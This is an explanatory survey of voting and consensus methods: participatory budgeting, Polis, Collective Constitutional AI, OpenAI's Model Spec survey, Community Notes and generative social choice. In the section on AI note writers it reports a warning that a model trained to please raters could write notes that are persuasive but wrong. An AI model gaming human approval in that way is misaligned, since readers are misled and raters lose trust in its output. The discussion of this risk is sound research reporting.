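Yang and colleagues asked 180 students in Zurich to vote on 24 projects in a fictional participatory budget. They then showed the students the outcomes of the greedy rule and equal shares, labelled only "Method A" and "Method B". One group read how the methods worked, a second saw how many voters got something they wanted, and a third saw how the money was spread across districts and types of project. After these explanations, the students judged the equal shares outcome to be fairer. However, they were young and well educated, and no real projects depended on their votes.

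The same students found approval ballots and rankings of five projects easiest to use, but felt that ranking and distributing ten points expressed their views best. They most often recommended the ranking for city use. In an experiment with 1,800 people, Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, found instead that participants had the best experience when they approved a fixed number of projects.

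Among people who had just taken part in Aarau's real vote, support for using equal shares again averaged 6.49 on a scale from 1 to 10, which is only mildly positive. Odermatt and colleagues report that the method was difficult to explain and to understand. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) re-ran 35 of the city's votes and found that equal shares was fairer and only slightly reduced total satisfaction, but that residents might trust it less because it is harder to explain.

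Proponents of Equal Shares reply that voters need to understand the result more than the algorithm. Wieliczka published explanations of why individual projects lost, including how much money their supporters were short, and Winterthur gave participants "voting receipts" that showed how their votes had counted. The greedy rule needs no such explanation, because anyone can check its result against a list of vote totals.

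### Language models vote for absent citizens

Fairstein and colleagues also found that equal shares gave similar results with different ballot formats, and even when most people did not vote, while the greedy rule's results changed much more. In *Generative AI voting* (2026), Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras tested whether this stability helps when language models vote on behalf of people who abstain.

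They simulated 363 elections using data from Aarau and US presidential elections. For each voter, they gave a model a profile drawn from surveys, such as age, political interests and preferred kinds of project, and asked it to fill in that person's ballot. They used six models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3, and compared the results with real ballots. For every pair of projects where a person ranked one above the other, they checked whether the model put the two in the same order.

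The models matched people's individual choices 84.5% of the time in the two-candidate US elections, but only 5.7% of the time in the real Aarau vote, which had 33 projects. Under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, however, the winners chosen collectively by the models matched those chosen by people about 70% of the time on average, 31.6% higher than under the greedy rule.

Majumdar and colleagues suggest that such poor ballots still produce similar winners because cheap projects need few supporters under equal shares and so tend to win regardless of who votes. When 80% of Aarau's voters were missing, 84% of the original winners still won. Under the greedy rule, a few expensive projects take most of the money, so a small change near the top of the list can change much of the outcome.

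Part of the advantage comes from the measure, because equal shares has more winners and so more chances to match. When Majumdar and colleagues counted only as many winners as the greedy rule had, the advantage fell from 31.6% to 22.8%. Because equal shares is stable, a good match is also weak evidence that the models represented anyone well.

A second test addresses that question more directly. Majumdar and colleagues removed voters with low digital skills, little political engagement or little trust in institutions, who are the most likely to abstain, and had models vote in their place. They then measured how much of the resulting change in the outcome the models reversed. For example, if abstention lowers the match with the full result to 80% and the models raise it to 90%, they have recovered half the loss.

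In one test, models voted on behalf of 94 of 126 people with little political engagement. Under equal shares, they recovered up to 50% more of the loss than when they voted on behalf of people chosen at random. The proportional rules recovered more than the greedy rule, but only by 7.5% on average, or 6.7% with the same number of winners, which is a much smaller advantage than the overall match suggests.

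The "absent" citizens in these tests had voted, so there were real ballots to compare with the models' predictions. They had also answered long surveys, and the models relied heavily on their answers about the projects they liked. Removing those answers reduced the match with the real ballots by 18.1%, more than removing any other part of the profile. A city would rarely know this much about residents who don't take part.

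## Writing a chatbot's principles from public votes: Polis and Collective Constitutional AI

Polis, an open-source web application first developed in 2012, lets people propose and vote at the same time, whereas participatory budgeting collects proposals first and votes later. An organiser poses a question, and participants answer it in short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements. Taiwan used Polis to help work out how to regulate Uber. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic used it to let about 1,000 Americans write principles for a chatbot.

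### From votes to a consensus score

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software turns votes into opinion groups:

1. It records each "agree" as +1, each "disagree" as −1 and each "pass" as 0. Where a participant has not voted on a statement, it fills in the average of the other votes on that statement.
2. It leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.
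3. It places people on a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which votes vary most. People who vote alike end up close together.
4. It tries dividing the map into two, three, four and five clusters, and keeps the number that separates people best.

Polis then estimates how likely the members of each cluster are to agree with a statement:

(1 + "agree" votes in the cluster) / (2 + all votes in the cluster)

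Multiplying these estimates across clusters gives the statement's group-informed consensus, also called group-aware consensus. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody in the cluster has voted.

Suppose Polis puts the 60 members of group A from the earlier example in one cluster and the 40 members of B and C in another. Everyone votes on every statement, including the compromise M and a new statement, V, which all of A and 18 members of B approve.

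| Statement | "Agree" in A's cluster (60) | "Agree" in B and C's cluster (40) | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 60 | 18 | 78 | 61/62 × 19/42 = 0.45 |
| M | 35 | 40 | 75 | 36/62 × 41/42 = 0.57 |
| Any A statement | 60 | 0 | 60 | 61/62 × 1/42 = 0.02 |

V has the most approvals but M has the higher score, because a low rate of agreement in either cluster lowers the product. Both clusters count equally, whatever their size. This is a form of bridging, which Community Notes on the platform X does with matrix factorisation instead. It is not proportional representation, because a statement that only B's members approve scores 0.01, so a slate of the highest-scoring statements could easily contain none of B's own.

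### Are the clusters real?

Polis always divides participants into at least two opinion groups, even if their opinions vary evenly from one extreme to the other. It also fills in missing votes with averages, which pulls people who voted on few statements towards the middle of the map. Polis moves them back outwards, but Small and colleagues acknowledge that this correction can be too strong early on. They also found a bug that made the correction too weak when moderators had removed many statements.

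The number of clusters can determine which statement wins. Suppose 55 members of A and all 30 members of B approve a statement W, but nobody in C does.

| Statement | Score with B and C in one cluster | Score with three clusters |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| M | 0.57 | 0.52 |

C's ten members can practically veto W if they have a cluster of their own, but not if they share one with B. Scores from different discussions are also hard to compare, because they depend on the number of clusters. A statement with 85% agreement in every cluster scores 0.72 with two clusters and 0.44 with five.

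Random clusters would do less harm than a real division that hides a smaller one, as when C is merged into B's cluster. If Polis divided people at random, both halves would agree with each statement at about the same rate. The score would then be roughly the square of the overall approval rate, and the ranking would match a plain count of approvals.

### When people see only a few statements

Participants in the Taiwanese discussion of ride-sharing submitted 197 statements but voted on fewer than 11 each, on average. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) ask whether such sparse votes are enough to choose a representative slate. Besides its clusters, Polis lists the statements with the most support among people who saw them, which amounts to approval voting. If 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, the list contains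 only the first set. Justified representation (JR) would require at least one statement that the 49% agree with.

Halpern and colleagues prove that deciding in advance which statements to show to whom makes even JR impractical to guarantee. The problem arises even when the slate has only two places. Suppose half the participants approve only statement 1, while the other half approve only statements 2 and 3. A slate with JR must include statement 1. But all three statements have 50% support, so they can't be told apart unless someone votes on at least two of them. Picking two at random would leave out statement 1 a third of the time.

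Nobody knows beforehand which three statements matter, so a fixed plan has to show a large share of all possible pairs, and the number of questions grows with the square of the number of statements. For larger slates, some patterns are harder, and the number of questions grows at least with the eleventh power of the number of statements. For 200 statements, 200¹¹ is about 2 × 10²⁵, although the theorem does not give the constant that multiplies it.

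The problem becomes manageable if earlier votes determine what later participants see. Halpern and colleagues' method starts with any slate and shows it to new participants together with some other statements. It uses their votes to estimate which outside statement would add most to the score under proportional approval voting (PAV), then swaps it in for the statement whose removal would lower the score least. It stops when no addition would raise the average score per person by at least 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of places on the slate. At that point the slate satisfies extended JR.

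The number of participants this requires grows only slightly faster than the number of statements. Still, with 200 statements, five places and 20 votes per person, the formula requires more than four billion participants to guarantee a 95% probability of success. That figure covers the worst case, so tests on real discussions better show what happens in practice.

For these tests, Halpern and colleagues took 13 Polis discussions with 87 to 1,000 participants, predicted the missing votes and let each simulated participant vote on 20 statements. They removed statements with more than 60% approval because keeping them would have made the task too easy. In 83% of cases, a refined version of their method, which reuses old votes and shows promising statements more often, met a condition that guarantees extended JR. Approval voting met it in 62% of cases, even with access to every vote. A slate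 that fails this condition may still satisfy extended JR, but adding one more statement would have helped people considerably.

Polis also uses earlier votes to choose what to show next, but it favours new statements, statements with wide agreement and those that help to place people on the map. The votes it collects may therefore be a poor guide to the missing ones. For this reason, *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) counts every missing vote as a disapproval instead of extrapolating from partial Polis ballots. However, *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) shows that, in one model of partial ballots, organisers can quickly compute whether a finished slate would satisfy JR whatever the missing votes turned out to be.

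### A thousand Americans and a constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. The developer writes a list of principles, called the constitution, and a model judges which of two responses fits a principle better. These judgments replace people's comparisons as training data. Anthropic's employees wrote the original constitution. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public to write another.

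Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, report that 1,002 US adults took part, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not race, which the survey company's tools did not allow them to include. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced confused and off-topic statements. The sample therefore represents Americans who were already following AI. The researchers thought the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but hearing of ChatGPT takes much less interest in AI than reading and talking about it.

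Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They voted on a reported average of 34 statements each, about an eighth of the 275 that remained after moderation.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements, removing any that were duplicate, hateful, nonsensical or irrelevant. It also removed statements that training a model on principles could not put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

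Polis found two clusters, with 708 and 386 people before the final data cleaning. The statements' scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70 and no natural cut-off. Huang and colleagues therefore matched the size of Anthropic's constitution, because the training method was known to work with a constitution of that size. They counted 95 separate ideas in it and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until these also contained 95 ideas. This put the threshold at 0.723, and more than half of the statements scored below it. If both clusters agreed with a statement equally often, it needed about 85% agreement in each.

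The team then merged similar statements so that an idea would not gain weight merely because many people had submitted it. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) concedes that keeping duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better. Merging could also blur what people had asked for. One participant's request for balanced information reflecting "both sides of the political spectrum" became part of a principle about "all sides of a situation".

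The last step was to rewrite each statement as an instruction for comparing responses. "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive" became "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive". The original statement bans threatening responses, but under the instruction a mildly threatening response can be chosen over a worse one.

The final text has 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's. About half of the concepts appear in both. The public version puts more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

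### How the trained model compared

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution. Human raters chose between the models' responses, and the team converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
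| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The two models were about equally capable. The gap in harmlessness corresponds to raters preferring the model with Anthropic's constitution in about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this gap barely statistically significant, while Anthropic had earlier reported no significant difference.

The public model was less biased in all nine categories of BBQ, a test that asks questions with too little information to answer and checks whether the model falls back on stereotypes. The improvements were especially large for disability and physical appearance. In a test based on opinion surveys, its answers matched those of Americans slightly less well, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more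 often.

Since everything else was the same, the difference in bias probably comes from the constitution. The public's involvement may not be the reason, because another small team of experts might also have written a list that reduced bias.

The tests also did not measure whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for individual principles. *SpecEval* (2025) later audited 16 models against their developers' own published rules, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 84%. Anthropic also used the same training prompts for both models, which it regards as a likely mistake because some of the public constitution's principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts.

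### What happened to contested principles

A statement could score 0.723 only if at least 72% of each cluster agreed with it, so the threshold was stricter than majority rule, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. But the threshold protected only the two clusters that Polis had found. A minority of 15% spread across both could have opposed every principle without keeping any out. Under PAV, a group of that size could get about 11 of 75 places if its members agreed on enough other statements.

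Consensus scores may also filter out controversial statements. The organisers supplied 21 example statements of their own and tagged eight as potentially controversial. At least nine of the other 13 appear almost word for word in the final constitution, but only one of the controversial eight, about conspiracy theories, has a clear counterpart. Statements about free speech, marginalised communities and support for democracy are all missing. So are two opposing statements, one putting the common good ahead of individual rights and the other putting individual liberty first. Huang and colleagues say these two failed because the clusters disagreed.

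Counting approvals would not reveal this loss. The smaller cluster had 35% of the participants, so its proportional share would be about 26 of the 75 accepted statements. Its average member agreed with at least 72% of them, or about 54. By that measure the cluster got about twice its share, even though the constitution contains little of what set it apart.

Huang and colleagues see the high level of agreement as a strength, because people are less likely to reject principles that their own group supports. This is a good argument for including the shared principles, but it does not settle how the model should respond when users ask about free speech or individual liberty. Those responses depend on the remaining principles and the rest of the model's training.

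Even the accepted principles can conflict. One favours the response most likely to follow the conversation "without filter", while another favours the most courteous response. Participants voted on each statement separately and didn't rank them, which left the trade-off to the model. Huang and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping every statement and giving higher-scoring ones more weight in training. Contested principles would then have some influence, although opposing ones might largely cancel each other out.

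### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI asked people to judge specific responses instead of general principles. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of just over 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the ideal response, ranked four responses to each prompt, and explained their choices.

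OpenAI compared these rankings with those of its model GPT-5 Thinking and did not use a voting rule to combine participants' rankings. The model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Its rankings matched participants' rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of responses, chance would produce 50%. OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec.

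The largest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers looked for changes that would bring the Spec closer to participants' views, both by reading the responses themselves and by having a reasoning model propose amendments. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) give three of the outcomes:

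| Participants' preference | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or candidate | Adopted as a clarification |
| More political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until OpenAI has developed safeguards |

The refusal has a reasonable basis. Participants compared responses to individual prompts, and a persuasive message that seems harmless in a single conversation could be harmful if a campaign sent millions like it. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* rules out using its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. But participants had no chance to consider this argument and change their minds, or to vote on the final proposals. The organisers of Anthropic's project had considerable discretion over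 the wording, but they selected statements by a fixed rule. OpenAI's participants had no comparable assurance that a widely shared preference would be adopted.

OpenAI also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research, which it suggests could define several default behaviours for people with different values. The company had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people before this survey, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still listed collective alignment among the forms of public feedback the company was investing in.

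## Community Notes: replacing majority rule with agreement across camps

Polis gives its highest scores to statements that every opinion group accepts. The social network X, formerly Twitter, uses the same bridging principle to choose which Community Notes to show beneath posts. Volunteers write these short notes to correct a misleading post or add missing context, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". A post may have several proposed notes, and the ratings determine which of them, if any, X shows to everyone. Unlike an election, this process does not have to produce a winner, and most proposed notes are never shown.

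### The 84% rule

Community Notes began in January 2021 as an American pilot called Birdwatch. Until 28 February 2022, a note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its ratings were positive, and as unhelpful if at most 29% were. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, call this a majority rule, although the threshold for a helpful note was far above half.

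The bar applied only to the people who happened to rate a note. Contributors tended to approve notes by people who shared their politics and to reject notes by opponents. A note could therefore pass with support from only one camp if few members of the other camp rated it. Opponents who supplied just over 16% of a note's ratings could also block it, even if everyone else found it helpful. Researchers warned early on that coordinated groups could exploit the rule.

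### How the bridging model scores a note

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which they developed at Twitter. It treats "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating as follows:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

- The overall mean reflects how readily contributors call notes helpful.
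- Leniency is high for a rater who likes almost everything, so that person's praise says little about any one note.
- Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers. If the rater's and the note's have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating, and if the signs differ, it lowers it.
- The note's helpfulness is the part of its ratings that the other terms do not explain. X uses only this number to decide whether to show the note.

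The model starts with a table of who gave which rating to which note, most of it blank, and searches for the numbers that best reproduce the existing ratings. It uses no data on anyone's politics. The technique is called matrix factorisation because it approximates a large table by multiplying much shorter lists of numbers.

The viewpoints the model finds correspond to politics. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that in the United States, 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress have viewpoints with the same sign, and 94.6% of those on posts by Democrats have the opposite sign. They found that the model also picks up the main political divide in the 12 other countries they studied.

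When one camp praises a note, the model could attribute the praise either to the note's helpfulness or to a shared viewpoint. It penalizes large helpfulness scores more heavily than large viewpoint values (0.15 times the square of the score, but only 0.03 times the square of a viewpoint), so it attributes praise to viewpoint wherever it can. Viewpoint cannot explain praise from both camps, because a viewpoint that raises the predictions for one camp lowers them for the other, and only a higher helpfulness score raises both.

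A note appears under the post if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40. It gets the status "not helpful" if its score is −0.08 or below. A note with a score in between gets the status "needs more ratings", regardless of how many ratings it already has.

### Four notes on one post

Suppose the overall mean is 0.4, all raters are equally lenient, and the model has given left-wing raters a viewpoint of +1 and right-wing raters −1. Four notes on the same post have 20 ratings each, all either "helpful" or "not helpful".

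| Note | "Helpful" ratings from the left | "Helpful" ratings from the right | Share helpful | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 20 | No ratings | 100% | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 90% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 80% | 0.19 | 0.35 |

The first three notes pass the 84% rule, but only Note 3 passes the bridging rule. For Note 2, the model predicts a rating of 0.4 + 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.98 from the left and 0.4 + 0.09 − 0.49 = 0 from the right. These predictions match the real ratings almost exactly, yet the note's helpfulness score is only 0.09. Nobody rated Note 1 unhelpful, but it scores no better because nobody on the right has rated it.

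The same calculation can be applied to the 100 people in the earlier example, with A on one side and B and C on the other. The compromise M scores 0.34. Statement V, which has more approvals, scores 0.28, and an ordinary A statement scores 0.09. Polis ranks the three in the same order. None of them reaches the threshold of 0.40, but M would score 0.42 and pass if the overall mean were 0.3 instead of 0.4. The threshold therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of people who must agree.

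Unlike Polis, Community Notes places people on a continuous scale, so its results cannot depend on the number of clusters. But the original model has only one scale, so a small group whose disagreements do not follow the main political divide gets no special protection. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second scale, which hardly improved the predictions.

The full procedure also filters out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. After a first run, it removes raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time and people who have written too many poor notes, and then fits the model again. In the original data, these last filters removed about half of the raters. They keep out careless and hostile raters, but also people who sincerely disagree with the consensus. X has since added separate models for newer regions, for communities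 that do not use English and for certain topics, according to *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025).

### What changed after the switch

Wojcik and colleagues tested the bridging rule in a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021. Some saw only a misleading tweet, while others also saw a note. Notes chosen by bridging made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Republicans also found the bridging notes about ten percentage points more helpful, and Democrats about three.

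However, the team used this survey to choose among several algorithms, and choosing the best performer this way tends to overstate how well it works. In a second survey, in April 2022, notes reduced agreement by only 26%, though this survey also included notes that scored too low to appear on Twitter. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, but only about half of Republicans did.

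Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it. They analysed 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors, counting people active in both periods twice. They fitted the bridging model to both periods to compare contributors' estimated viewpoints. These viewpoints formed two distinct camps before the switch, and the division became less pronounced over the following months.

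They also mapped which contributors consistently approved or rejected each other's notes:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment (0 = no more divided than chance, 1 = two perfectly opposed groups) | 0.740 | 0.649 |
| Share of relationships that were negative | 32% | 39% |

After the switch, contributors rejected each other's notes more often, but less along political lines. The pattern was similar among people who had taken part before it. Bertani and colleagues suggest that rejections rose partly because new contributors earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the final results, and it is easier to spot a flaw in a note than to check that its sources support it.

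The new rule gave a smaller share of notes a "helpful" or "not helpful" status than the old one, though this share grew over time. It is less clear whether the notes improved. Independent evaluators judged 160 notes, 80 from each period, and the average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but with so few notes the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). Bertani and colleagues picked these notes at random, whatever their status, so the test compares the notes people wrote rather than those the rule selected.

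The study is observational, so it cannot show that the new rule caused any of these changes. The number of people rating notes doubled between the two periods, from 6,155 to 12,813, and Twitter and the news were changing too. But a banner told contributors that majority rule no longer applied, so it is plausible that some of them adapted.

### Few notes, often too late

By March 2025, contributors had written 1.88 million notes and given them 135 million ratings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X showed only 12.0% of the notes that called a post misleading. Another 2.8% had the status "not helpful", and the remaining 85.2% were never decided either way.

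Many posts do not even get a proposed note. Since 2024, ordinary users have been able to request one. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Request a Note*, found that 53.6% of English-language posts with at least five requests received a proposed note. Political posts were less likely to receive one.

Once a note appears, people share the post much less. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, compared posts that received a visible note with similar posts that did not. They estimate that a note reduced later reposts by 61.2%. But a typical note took 18.1 hours to appear, and on average half of the reposts a post received in its first 36 hours came within 6.25 hours. Notes therefore prevented only 14.9% of all reposts. They would have prevented 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after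 the post.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, used a different statistical method on posts from 2023. They found that sharing fell by 46.1% after a note appeared and by 11.6% overall. Both methods thus show a large effect on later sharing but a modest effect in total. The delay may have shortened a little since then; Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a median of 15 hours and 17 minutes in early 2025.

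### Supernotes: merging several notes into one

Some notes fail because they sound partisan or contain only part of the relevant information. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to merge several proposed notes into one that people on both sides might accept. In the paper's example, a post announces that President Biden will cancel medical debt if re-elected. One proposed note says that the president lacks the authority, and another says that the administration plans to remove medical debt from credit reports. The Supernote states both facts in neutral language.

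The system works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o mini writes 100 candidate notes, using different selections of the proposed ones.
2. A second model, trained on 2.1 million real ratings, predicts how a random sample of contributors would rate each candidate.
3. The Community Notes algorithm turns these predicted ratings into a helpfulness score.
4. The system discards candidates that are biased, speculative or too long, or that contain new or broken links, and picks the highest-scoring one left.

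De and colleagues tested the simulated raters by using them to predict which existing note on a post had the highest real score. The predictions were right 70% of the time, nearly twice as often as chance.

De and colleagues then asked 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, to compare Supernotes with the best existing notes on a pool of 100 posts. They preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. The 20 participants in a follow-up preferred it to a randomly chosen candidate 61.5% of the time, so using simulated raters to choose among the candidates improved on merging alone.

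These results come from favourable cases, because De and colleagues included only posts where their model predicted that the Supernote would beat the existing notes and score above 0.40. When they applied the Community Notes algorithm to the participants' ratings, Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the existing notes 0.24. Supernotes were clearly better, but the average one would still not have appeared on X.

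### AI writers and human raters

In June 2025, Li, De and colleagues proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* letting AI models write notes while only people rate them. They argued that trust in the programme depends on who judges the notes, not on who writes them. X admitted its first AI writer on 2 September 2025. AI writers must pass quality checks on 50 trial notes, after which they can submit more notes per day if more of their notes succeed.

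The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer, which drafts notes with two versions of the Grok model. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report its results for 2–29 June 2026:

| Measure | Community Writer's share |
|---|---|
| Proposed notes | 41% |
| Notes shown on X | 52% |
| Views of shown notes | 55% |
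| Ratings used | 22% |

Among posts with a visible note, 42% had proposals only from AI writers and 30% only from people. The number of notes shown per day grew by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. These figures come from the platform's own team, which runs both the programme and the Community Writer. The team measures a note's quality by whether contributors approve of it, not by whether it is accurate.

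R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an outside analysis of earlier data, found a similar pattern. It covers September 2025 to March 2026, when AI writers produced 7.4% of all notes. X showed 18.0% of these, compared with 8.9% of notes by people. Among political notes, it showed 15.8% of those by AI writers and 5.7% of those by people. However, AI writers can choose posts where a note is likely to succeed. The Community Writer, for example, uses a model to predict this before it starts writing. The higher rates therefore don't prove that AI models write better notes than people about the same posts.

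Li and colleagues warned that AI writers could overwhelm the volunteers who rate notes. The Community Writer reduces this risk by withdrawing notes that look unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. The volunteers still decide which notes appear, but the software can now withdraw a note before they reach a verdict.

They also warn that a model trained to please raters could learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, or that offend nobody and say little. X trained one of the Community Writer's two Grok models on what contributors had previously found helpful. This risk is harder to address, since bridging can filter out notes that appeal to only one side but not errors that both sides miss.

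### When people disagree about facts

Bridging also withholds accurate notes when one camp rejects them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes written in the same period:

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

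X showed 39% of the notes about scams and impersonation. Some election notes may have failed to appear because they were poor, but Stewart and colleagues cite a report that 74% of accurate notes correcting election misinformation never appeared.

For example, in June 2026, after the Los Angeles mayoral primary, posts falsely claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. An automated news feed had updated some candidates' totals a minute before Pratt's, and he had gained 21,870 votes, more than either main rival. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) reports 60 notes on 29 posts with about 25 million views between them. Fifty-one notes corrected the claim, many citing official results, but X showed none of them. Nearly all had plenty of ratings but no agreement between the camps.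 Thirteen of the notes came from AI writers, and the extra notes did not help.

DiResta concludes that the system may be testing for agreement between opposing camps rather than for truth. That seems right, although requiring agreement also kept out eight notes that defended the false claim. Under the 84% rule, either side's notes could have appeared, depending on who rated them. X could lower the threshold to show a larger number of accurate notes on divisive subjects, but this would also let through more one-sided ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest using professional fact-checkers alongside Community Notes. This would cover some of these cases but bring back the complaints about bias that made a volunteer system attractive.

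### Coordinated raters

Because agreement has to be broad, a small group may be able to block it. In the example with four notes, Note 3 passed with 18 "helpful" ratings out of 20. With one fewer, its score would have been 0.39 and it would not have appeared. Some rules for choosing a group statement let each group block options only in proportion to its size, but Community Notes has no such limit.

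In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) used simulations to find out how many dishonest raters it would take to manipulate the algorithm. They modelled a group of raters who marked down helpful notes favouring one side but rated all other notes honestly. When this group made up about 20% of raters, the algorithm stopped publishing helpful notes for that side altogether, while other notes were unaffected. A smaller group could do similar damage by marking down helpful notes from every side.

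Real raters may behave differently from simulated ones. X could notice a targeted campaign because notes favouring one side would become scarce, but it would still have to distinguish the campaign from sincere disagreement, which can produce the same ratings. The filter for unreliable raters may not help much, since the campaign's members would agree with the consensus on most other notes.

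## Generative social choice: summarising a population in five statements

Polis and Community Notes choose among submitted texts, so a statement that nobody thought of cannot win, even if most people would have preferred it. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats every possible statement on a question as an option. It gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, where the ballot had no intermediate option, although one might have had much more support.

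Nobody can list all possible statements or ask people to vote on them. Participants instead describe their opinions in their own words, and a language model uses these descriptions to answer two kinds of question:

- A discriminative query asks how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement.
- A generative query asks for a new statement that suits part of a group. It specifies a number *r*, and the perfect answer is the statement whose *r*-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible.

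For a group of 40 people, if *r* is 40, the model must produce the statement that the least satisfied member likes best. If *r* is 1, it must produce a statement that fits one person perfectly, whatever the others think. If *r* is 20, the statement has to please 20 of the 40, and the model can choose the 20 who have most in common.

Social choice theory relies on proofs, but hardly anything can be proved about what a language model will write. Fish and colleagues therefore first prove that their procedure represents people fairly if the model answers every query perfectly, then test how close a real model comes to doing so. The proof stays valid as models improve, but it does not guarantee that a particular slate is fair if the model's answers used to produce it were poor.

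### Twenty people per statement

Justified representation (JR) only ensures that a large group with a shared option does not go entirely unrepresented. Suppose the 100 people in the earlier example choose five statements, so the quota is 20. A slate with the compromise M, one A statement and three C statements satisfies JR because everyone approves at least one of the five, even though C's ten members get three of the five places.

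Fish and colleagues propose a stricter guarantee, balanced justified representation (BJR). A slate satisfies BJR if every person can be matched to one of its statements, with equally many people per statement (here 20), so that no group has a valid complaint. A group has a valid complaint if it has at least 20 members, all of them rate the same statement at or above some level, and each rates their own matched statement below that level.

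The slate with three C statements fails this test. It matches 60 people to C statements, and at least 50 of them belong to A or B. B has only 30 members, so at least 20 of the 60 belong to A, and they would all prefer an A statement.

The following procedure always satisfies BJR if the model answers perfectly:

1. Ask for the statement whose 20th-highest rating, among the people not yet matched, is as high as possible.
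2. Predict how each of these people would rate it, and match it to the 20 who rate it highest.
3. Set those 20 aside and repeat until there are five statements.

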